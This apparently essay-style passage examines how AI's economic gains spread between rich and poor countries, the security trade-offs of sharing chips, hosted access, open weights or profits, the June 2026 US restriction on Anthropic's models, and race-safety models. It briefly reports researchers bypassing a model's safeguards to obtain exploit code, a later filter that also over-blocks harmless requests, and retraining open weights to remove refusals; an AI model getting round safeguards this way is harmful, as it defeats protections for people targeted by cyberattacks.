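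Better internet access would close only part of the gap. In the first quarter of 2026, about 90 per cent of people in the North were online and 66 per cent in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South. If internet access in the South rose to the North's level and the same share of its internet users used AI, about 21 per cent of people in the South would use AI. That would close almost half of the 12-point gap in AI use. Closing the rest would depend on skills, language, cost and how useful people find AI in their work.

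This calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft also uses internet access to estimate AI use. The company starts with data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's mix of devices and operating systems. The adjustment is larger in countries where most people go online by phone, so the figures for the poorest countries are probably the least reliable.

### Where the compute is and who owns it

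The chips that run AI are spread far less evenly than its users. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined nine companies that rent out computing power and together have about 70 per cent of the world's public cloud market. They counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these regions, 132 had AI accelerators, the specialised chips that AI needs, and those 132 were in just 33 countries. Only 24 countries had the infrastructure to train AI models.

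The census leaves out smaller cloud companies and the data centres that firms and governments build for themselves, so some of the remaining countries do have AI chips. A country can also use AI without hosting any chips. For example, a start-up in Lagos can rent chips in Ireland if it can pay in foreign currency and American export rules allow it.

Hawkins and her co-authors also ask which countries' companies own the data centres and which supply the chips. These questions matter more for income. If an American cloud company fills a data centre in Nairobi with American chips, Kenya gets some construction work, jobs and tax revenue, but most of the profit goes abroad. Ownership affects bargaining power too. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries without their own technology as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese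 models, with little influence over the standards for either.

### Arrival and intensity of use

The spread of earlier technologies gives reason to be cautious about counts of users. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated how long 25 technologies took to reach different countries over the past two centuries, and how intensively people there used them once they arrived. Newer technologies reached poor countries much sooner than older ones had, which narrowed the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries, but the gap in intensity of use widened.

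For example, a country might have had telephones since 1900 but still only one for every hundred people in 1950. In the 2013 version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that the two trends together account for 80 per cent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Slow arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

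AI has arrived almost everywhere faster than any of those technologies, which fits the first trend. Microsoft's figures can't be used to test the second, because Microsoft counts a person who asked a chatbot one question in three months the same as a programmer who runs several AI agents all day.

Anthropic's data come closer to measuring intensity. The company's usage index divides a country's share of the use of its chatbot, Claude, by that country's share of the world's working-age population. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. On average, a working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as one in India. By July 2026, Australia ranked first, with more than six times its expected share, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026).

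Claude is only one product, and people in poor countries may prefer cheaper ones, so the index probably overstates the gap for AI as a whole. Anthropic also found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person than another used Claude about 0.7 per cent more. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income would use Claude about a fifth as much, which makes Claude use very unequal, but somewhat less so than income.

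AI use is evening out across American states. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that use per person could be equal across them in two to five years if the trend continued, but differences between countries persisted. American states share a language, a currency and a reliable electricity supply. Their convergence suggests that markets spread AI quickly where those conditions exist, but it doesn't show that markets will create those conditions in Malawi.

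Using AI also has to make people more productive. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists poor electricity supply, data, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles. It recommends "small AI", or cheap, task-specific tools suited to local languages and needs. A model that identifies crop diseases from a photograph could help a farmer a good deal if she can also buy the right treatment.

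### How cheap labour could lose its value

A poor country might lose income even if it uses AI intensively. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could undo some of developing countries' gains from trade. Their argument starts from poor countries' main advantage in world trade, which has been cheap labour. Foreign companies moved work to them because wages were low, and countries such as South Korea and China used the resulting exports to build up skills and capital until wages rose.

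Automation weakens the advantage of low wages by letting companies do the same work with fewer people. In a hypothetical example, an American bank pays $5 to have a customer's call answered in Ohio and $1.50 to have it answered in Manila. If an AI system can handle the call for 50 cents, the call centre in Manila can keep the work only by cutting its price by two-thirds, and most of that cut would have to come from wages.

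If the bank switches to AI, then on each call it saves $1, the AI company earns 50 cents, and the Philippines loses $1.50 in export income. The bank may pass its saving on to customers, but most of them are American. A Filipino worker who loses her job might well use a free chatbot to look for another, and Microsoft would then count her as an AI user.

When labour becomes less important, a larger share of income goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as capital, patents, chips and data. AI models cost a great deal to develop and much less to copy, which favours a few large suppliers, mostly in rich countries, that can serve the whole world. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI may also save natural resources, which would reduce demand for the other main export of many poor countries.

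A rich country could tax those who gain from AI and compensate the workers who lose, but the Philippines can't tax an American AI company on calls it answers for an American bank, even if Filipino workers used to answer them. AI might therefore make the world richer overall but leave some countries poorer.

Falling prices weaken the argument that AI's gains won't spread without deliberate sharing. If AI developers compete so hard that they earn little profit, most of the gain goes to users, who can live anywhere. Open-weight models add to the pressure on profits. However, far fewer companies make advanced chips, so owners of chipmaking technology might keep the returns that AI developers can't. Cheaper AI also hurts workers such as those in a Manila call centre, because it lowers the price they have to match.

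The danger varies among poor countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues cite estimates that AI could substantially affect up to 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Korinek and Stiglitz's mechanism therefore threatens the Philippines and India sooner than Malawi, where most people farm. Malawi would lose a route to growth that it hasn't yet been able to take.

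### What the projections add

In April 2025 Cerutti and colleagues published *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, which projects AI's effects over ten years. They first estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each country, based on how many jobs AI can affect, how well prepared the country is, and how much access it has to chips, data and other technology. They then put these estimates into a model of world trade and growth.

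In the model, AI raises world output by 1.3 per cent if it improves productivity slowly and by nearly 4 per cent if it does so quickly. The United States gains most, with increases of 1.9 and 5.6 per cent in the two cases, and advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. China's gains are near the middle because it is well prepared for AI but relies more on manufacturing, where AI can affect fewer jobs.

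When Cerutti and colleagues limited poorer countries' access to AI in their model, the effect on American growth became more than three times the effect on growth in low-income countries. They mention national security as one reason governments might restrict access, so policies that put competition first could widen the gap. When they instead improved poorer countries' preparedness, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

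The IMF result is less pessimistic than Korinek and Stiglitz's argument in one important way, since low-income countries still gain and fall behind only because others gain more. But the model represents labour markets simply and doesn't track unemployment, so it isn't well suited to testing what would happen to a country whose main exports lost their value. It also leaves out inequality within countries.

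The unequal result depends heavily on the economists' assumption that countries with more office work and better institutions would gain more from AI. The assumption is reasonable, but AI might be most valuable where skilled people are scarce. A diagnostic tool may add much more in a district that has no doctor than in a Boston hospital full of specialists. The WTO simulations described earlier give a more optimistic outlook for low-income economies that improve their digital infrastructure and adopt AI widely. In both sets of projections, poor countries do worse when they have less access to AI or are less ready to use it.

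UNDP's December 2025 report presents divergence as a risk that policy can reduce. Its title refers to the Great Divergence, the period after the Industrial Revolution when Europe and North America became far richer than other regions. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told journalists that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of convergence (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025). He was more cautious in his own presentation of the findings, *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), which began with a "humility check" on technology forecasts, recalling that Thomas Edison expected films to replace books.

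### Young workers in rich countries

Markets may not spread the gains within countries either. Three studies from 2026 looked for AI's effects on young workers, who are often the first affected when hiring changes, and reached different conclusions.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford compared employment in American jobs with different levels of exposure to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), they report that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They didn't find large losses across the whole workforce. The 19 per cent is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed one in five of these jobs.

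The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that, after generative AI became widely available in late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests other causes, such as a weak economy.

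These results can all be true. Employers might hire fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff, which would affect hiring before total employment. Software development, one of the most exposed occupations, fits this pattern. Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025 to about 2.2 million, but the total could rise even if there were fewer openings for new graduates.

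Some people earn income from shares or property as well as from jobs. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses household data and an economic model to study how AI could affect both. Earlier automation mostly replaced lower-paid workers, while AI could replace many well-paid ones and so narrow the wage gap. But well-paid workers can often use AI to become more productive, and they own more of the capital whose value AI raises. Wealth inequality could therefore grow even if wage inequality fell.

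The three employment studies use data from France, Canada and the United States, so they can't show whether workers in poor countries are losing jobs to AI, such as young Filipinos in call centres.

### The measurement that would decide the question

The most useful measure would be the change in real national income per person that AI causes in each country, with separate figures for the poorer half of the population. National income is better than gross domestic product (GDP) because it excludes profits that go to foreign owners. If an American company owned a data centre in Nairobi, the profit would count towards Kenya's GDP but not its national income. The measure would also include losses that counts of AI users miss, such as the lost income if a bank stopped paying a call centre in Manila because of AI.

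Measuring only national income would miss some benefits of free services. A mother who uses a chatbot to recognise a dangerous fever may save her child's life without adding anything to national income, so researchers would also have to measure health and learning directly. For many people in poor countries, these benefits could matter more than any change in their pay.

It is hard to separate AI's effect on incomes from other influences, but one way is to use the fact that models become good at different languages at different times, as happened with Korean. When they become good at Yoruba or Swahili, economists could compare the earnings of people who speak that language with those of similar people whose languages models still handle badly. They would have to allow for people who already use AI in English or French, and the comparison wouldn't show how much work foreign customers had withdrawn.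 Trade statistics could help with that by showing whether payments to poor countries for services such as call centres and data entry were falling as AI improved.

If these studies found that AI was raising incomes in poor countries at least as fast as in rich ones, governments would have a good reason to leave most of the distribution between countries to markets. If AI use kept rising while export earnings fell, cheaper subscriptions wouldn't replace the lost income. Connecting the 2.2 billion people who are offline needn't wait for either result, because they can't use AI at any price without internet access.

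## Ways of sharing AI's benefits and the security risks of each

If markets leave poor countries behind, governments and companies could deliberately share the gains from AI. What they share affects security as well as income. An attacker with access to a powerful AI model can use it to help with a cyberattack, whereas a cash grant to a hospital would be hard to misuse that way.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to share AI's benefits: sharing the resources developers need to build AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI makes. Some supporters of benefit sharing want faster growth in poor countries, some want those countries to be able to develop and regulate technology for themselves, and some want allies or customers.

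### Chips, skills and data

A government, development bank or company can help people in poorer countries build or adapt AI themselves by donating chips, paying part of their cloud computing bills, training engineers or publishing data sets. Several countries could also jointly fund a shared pool of compute, as European states jointly fund the particle physics laboratory CERN.

If a donor paid for a university in Lilongwe to use a few hundred advanced chips, the university's researchers could train a speech model in Chichewa without having to persuade a foreign company that the market is worth serving. Chips alone may achieve very little, because the researchers would also need recordings, electricity and engineers, and engineers often leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

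Chips are useful for almost any kind of AI, which also makes them risky to share. The government could move them from the university to its security services, or an official could sell them to a buyer whom export controls are meant to stop. A few hundred chips would be enough to retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refused dangerous requests. Training a frontier model would take far more, since the compute for a single leading training run may cost as much as $1 billion by 2027.

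How much control the donor gives up depends on where the chips are. Once they are in Lilongwe, the donor can't easily stop anyone from using them. If the university rents them from a cloud provider, the provider can close the account. It could also analyse how the university uses the chips, to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Some researchers hope to build similar checks into the chips, though this needs much more work. The university might reasonably prefer to own its chips, because a donor who can stop misuse can also stop a research project if relations worsen.

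A large transfer of chips could slow leading developers and delay discoveries that would have helped poor countries too. People who think frontier AI is advancing too fast to be safe would welcome the slowdown. A transfer of a few hundred chips would make no noticeable difference.

### Access to finished models

Using a model that a company has already developed costs a recipient much less than developing one. The company runs the model on its own computers, and people abroad use it through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. A government can pay part of the price, much as donors help poorer countries buy vaccines through the alliance Gavi.

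Without financial help, the price of AI can be too high for people in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount. Some governments offer finance on a small scale. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

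A clinic can use a model hosted by a company to draft letters or explain test results, and an attacker can try to use the same model to write malicious software. The company can refuse some requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Researchers call this arrangement structured access. It is probably the best protection available for a model that is both very useful and dangerous, but the clinic can't inspect the model, and the company and its government keep nearly all the control.

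Narrow-purpose tools avoid much of this problem. Someone who wants to build a weapon gains nothing from an app that identifies cassava disease. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors start with such tools and with internet infrastructure, since both can help people now at little risk. However, a general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs that no donor has thought to build a tool for.

Sharing defensive technology can also make everyone safer. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, so that satellites don't collide. Cybersecurity is a harder case, because a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

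### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can also publish a model's parameters, so that anyone with suitable chips can run, study and change it. This gives recipients far more control than hosted access does. A hospital could run the model on its own machines without sending patient records abroad, and could keep using the same version for ten years. Building applications on open models is a core part of the Indian government's national AI programme.

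A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model. Suppose researchers discover six months later that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company could add a filter or shut the model down if it had kept the model on its own servers. Instead, it could only publish a safer version and hope that people switched, and anyone who wanted to make the virus would keep the old one. People who have the weights can also train the model to ignore its safeguards.

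Developers have good reason to host a powerful model for a while before publishing it, since they can always release it later. The case for waiting is weaker if people can already download an equally capable model. It then depends on how much danger the new release would add, which changes whenever another developer publishes a better model.

Countries that use open-weight models still rely on somebody abroad to publish the next version.

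### A share of the profits

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, and usually the least dangerous. A government could spend it on nurses, roads or chips, and the donor wouldn't have given anyone a powerful model. Officials could steal the money or spend it on surveillance, as they can with other aid. Donors could pay people directly instead, though the government might object to foreigners deciding who gets the money. Recipients would gain no say in how companies develop AI unless they were paid in voting shares.

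The best-known proposal of this kind is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. Under the clause, a company promises in advance to share extreme profits. The amount due depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The sample schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

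Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $3 trillion, far more than any company earns today.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

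The company would owe about $371 billion, or 12 per cent of its profit. Divided equally among 8 billion people, this would be about $46 each. If it all went to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $530.

The payment would be much smaller if several companies shared the market. Three companies that each made $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion apiece, or about $26 billion in total, although their combined profit would be the same. A company that made $100 billion would owe nothing. The clause therefore insures against one company capturing an extraordinary share of the world's income, but it would do little for poor countries if AI profits were very large but not extraordinary. It would also need rules to stop companies from splitting up to stay in the lower brackets.

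Somebody would need the power to collect the money. If the company signed a contract with a trust, the trust could sue it, most likely in the company's home country. A family in Malawi probably couldn't sue unless the contract gave people like them the right to. Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to pay if the promise is legally binding from the start, but shareholders might challenge such a large gift. The home government could do more than any trust because it could require the payment by law, but it could also tax the profits first and spend the money at home.

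The record so far isn't encouraging. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was planning to drop the cap to attract investors, and it did so that October. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a set level.

The Windfall Trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The trust is exploring how an international institution could distribute AI profits to people around the world. Such an institution would settle who receives and distributes the money, but it couldn't make a company contribute.

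In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that would take contributions from governments and companies and spend them on compute, data and testing tools for countries that lack them. The fund would combine sharing money with sharing resources. It would also depend on generosity, which is often lacking. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

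A public fund could rely less on promises if it bought shares in AI companies and paid the dividends to people abroad. The fund would gain value as the companies did, which might be when workers in poor countries most needed help. But shares in leading developers are expensive. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 as $965 billion, so 1 per cent of the company would have cost almost $10 billion.

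### The June 2026 order against foreign users

In June 2026 the US government showed how suddenly people can lose access to a hosted model. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had given a small group of companies and agencies an early version of Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The aim was to let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

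Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts the release of two versions of a newer model on 9 June. The company offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous requests.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, the company shut both models down for everyone.

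The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If so, the order couldn't have kept that ability from foreigners.

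Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion. Officials couldn't know over one weekend what else the method might unlock, and Anthropic could restore a hosted model later, so there was a case for acting before investigating. But nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a German bank's security team lost access.

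The order also affected people who were helping to make AI safer, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments need in a shared crisis. Within a week of the order, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had asked the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

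### Trusted partners and the return of access

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, report that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the American ban. Delegates raised the idea mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

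Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, pointed out that the American and European financial systems are interconnected, so both sides would benefit if Europeans could use the best models safely. The National also quoted the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as saying that the potential of these technologies "should be available for all countries". His principle is much broader than the proposed scheme, which would have helped only those the US government trusted.

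*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that the scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended. In *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations said the United States was unlikely to take much interest in pledges to include developing economies.

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

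Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with plans to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

The EU waited much longer. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. Some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version after the US order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The agency got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it. It still couldn't use the newer version 5.1 at that point (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*).

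If the EU had to wait three months, a country with less money and influence would probably wait longer. Chatham House warned that talk of trusted partners would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with and without access. Countries without access still get some protection. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a web browser, everyone who updates the browser is safer, including people in Malawi. But the partner has no reason to check software that Malawi's tax office commissioned for itself. The tax office would need access to such a model, or help from someone who had it, to check that software.

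### China's offer of open-weight models

Less than a month after the order, Chinese officials and executives went to a UN summit in Geneva to promote models that other countries could download and keep. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes them telling ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia how open-source AI could help their economies, and compares the strategy with China's earlier building of ports and railways abroad. A week later, President Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

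The US State Department told Capelouto that Chinese promises of partnership give way to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. The US government also accuses Chinese developers of stealing American work through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. That is a serious complaint about who should profit from the models, but they are just as useful to a start-up in Zambia.

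The warning about dependence is more persuasive for a telecoms network than for a model already downloaded. Bias in the model's answers is a more reasonable concern. Chinese developers often don't disclose their training data, and studies have found that their models favour Beijing's position on sensitive subjects. An economic agency that used a DeepSeek model to research semiconductors might get slanted information about Taiwan.

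Defenders of these models reply that Western models have biases too, and that users can at least alter an open-weight model. Both points are fair, though a small agency may not notice a bias it isn't looking for. Some governments are choosing other suppliers. Cameroon, for example, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

Future open-weight models could pose a greater security problem. In June, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that China was getting closer to producing a competitor to Mythos while continuing to release open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. If a Chinese developer published a model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, anyone with enough chips could use it, including banks checking their own systems and criminal groups attacking them, and neither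 the Chinese nor the American government could recall it. American limits on hosted models would then do little to stop attackers but would still make it harder for allies to plan on using American AI.

### Whether sharing deepens dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit sharing is likely to strengthen the United States and China instead of the countries it is meant to help. They cite global health, where developing countries have provided genetic resources for research but usually have not received a fair share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. They also object that the word "benefits" can hide how much companies' profits depend on what they extracted from poorer countries.

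Dennis and colleagues describe two ways in which sharing could become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share a model generously, wait until hospitals and ministries relied on it, then threaten to withdraw it. The June order showed that the United States could carry out such a threat within hours, although the order wasn't a bargaining tactic, as far as the published accounts show.

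Refusing help wouldn't necessarily make a country more independent. A health ministry that turned down a subsidised American model might end up buying the same model at full price, or going without. Wiaterek and Snoeij want developing countries to bargain for better terms rather than refuse help. They suggest that India, with its enormous market, could demand both access to frontier models and the means to develop its own. Malawi has no such market, so it would need to negotiate as part of a group.

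Recipients can keep money, chips and downloaded models after a donor loses interest, but they can suddenly lose access to cloud compute and hosted models. Chips and downloaded models are also the hardest to protect against misuse. Money largely avoids this trade-off between lasting access and security, though it doesn't by itself give a country the skills to build AI or any influence over the companies that do.

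Wiaterek and Snoeij later helped write a more detailed proposal, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published that December. The proposal combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It makes safety part of the definition of benefit sharing, so giving someone a model too dangerous to release wouldn't count.

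This combination is sensible because a country that agrees to do without the most dangerous systems should get something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain. But as Dennis and colleagues note, that treaty created a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which has become more contentious. Benefit sharing could cause similar resentment if the countries that already had the most capable models also decided which capabilities were too dangerous for everyone else.

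In June the US government made that decision alone, and its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* presents the order as part of a shift towards decisions about access to frontier models being made quietly, outside open political debate. A fairer procedure would give affected countries the reasons for a restriction, let independent experts test the evidence, and set a date for review. Officials could still act immediately in an emergency, but they would have to justify the restriction soon afterwards.

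Sharing agreements could also require suppliers to give notice before withdrawing a model, except in an emergency. A hospital with six months' notice could test a replacement and retrain its staff, though a notice requirement wouldn't have helped anyone in June, when the order took effect immediately.

Countries can protect themselves against a supplier suddenly withdrawing access to its AI by keeping more than one supplier. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, the head of the country's ICT commission, is developing a national AI system on which start-ups can use either Chinese or American models. If the US government cut off an American model, a start-up could switch to a Chinese one, provided it had already checked that the Chinese model worked in Swahili.

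## Whether sharing the gains would make an AI race safer

Some people want to share AI's gains to prevent a disaster. They argue that a country has less reason to skip safety tests if it will get a good part of the benefits even when its rival wins. If they are right, a government that puts safety first should also favour sharing, at least with its rivals. Whether sharing would make the race safer depends largely on what the leading country shares and whether its rival believes the offer.

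### How a small lead limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later papers extend. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

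A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1 to the winner. If another team wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and would then get about s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore undercuts the leader when

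s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for the case where capabilities are public.

If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and e is 1, it can raise its safety only to 0.1 without risking defeat, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If e is 0.5, it can raise its safety to 0.2. If e is 0.1, it can be completely safe, because the follower could win with safety just under 0.9 but gets a payoff of 0.9 anyway by letting the leader win.

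Nobody can measure Δ or e for the United States and China, so the model is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

### Sharing proceeds and sharing capability

Armstrong and colleagues don't model payments between rivals, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the lead is 0.1, enmity is 0.5, and each government promises the other a fifth of the prize if it wins. The winner would then keep 0.8, and the loser would get 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower undercuts it when 0.8(s − 0.1) > 0.7s, which means when s is above 0.8. The leader can therefore raise safety from 0.2 to 0.8 without being undercut. The deal also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.2 (a 20 per cent chance of keeping everything) to 0.64 (an 80 per cent chance of keeping 0.8).

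Sharing capability, by contrast, can make the race less safe. If the leader gives its rival technology that halves the lead from 0.1 to 0.05, and enmity stays at 0.5, safety falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Enmity would also have to halve to keep safety at 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among ways to reduce enmity, but they don't work out how this would affect the lead.

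The same method gives results for other arrangements. All of them start from a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5.

| What the rivals share | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 80% | 0.20 |
| The leader alone promises its rival a fifth of the prize | 0.33 | 67% | 0.27 |
| Each promises the other a fifth of the prize | 0.80 | 20% | 0.64 |
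| Each promises half the prize to the world's poor | 0.30 | 70% | 0.23 |
| The leader gives its rival technology that halves the lead | 0.10 | 90% | 0.10 |

A promise by the leader alone does less than a mutual one because the follower could still keep everything if it won.

The row about the world's poor assumes that each rival values a donation half as much as keeping the money. It follows *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which extended the model to include pledges to good causes. The paper found that firms often gain by joining such a scheme, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the profits they give up. In its main example, two firms with enmity of 0.5 would both gain by pledging the whole prize if they considered the donation at most 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

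If the rivals place no value on helping the poor, the pledge doesn't change their behaviour. It shrinks the winner's and the loser's payoffs in the same proportion, so the follower has as much reason to cut corners on safety as before. The safety argument therefore gives only limited support to distributive justice. Direct payments to a rival reduce the danger more per dollar, but the rival is probably China or the United States, and a clinic in Malawi needs the money more than either country does.

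Sharing capability may also bring new competitors into the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always increases the risk when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.6, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 80 to 90 per cent.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would help laboratories share compute and data. Because sharing speeds up progress and raises the risk of catastrophe, the intermediary would charge a fee that matches the added risk. The fee could discourage the most dangerous deals, but it couldn't compensate for human extinction.

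### When catching up makes a rival more careful

The result about sharing capability is less certain than the one about sharing proceeds. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models states whose knowledge grows over time. A state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better.

In one example, the most powerful version of an AI system carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, and the version one step below carries a 1 per cent risk. A state that is behind has to take the 11 per cent risk to compete at all. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable system at a 1 per cent risk. Helping it catch up can make the race safer if enmity is high and the state was already close enough to have a real chance of winning. If enmity is moderate, or the state is far behind, it prefers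 to wait, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous.

In this model higher enmity never reduces the risk, which supports the argument for sharing proceeds. But sharing safety methods can increase the risk. In a low-enmity example, once the risk of deploying the most powerful version falls below about 17 per cent, both states start using it at every stage of the race, and the overall chance of disaster jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce that chance, so this is a reason to share safety methods that work very well rather than keep them secret.

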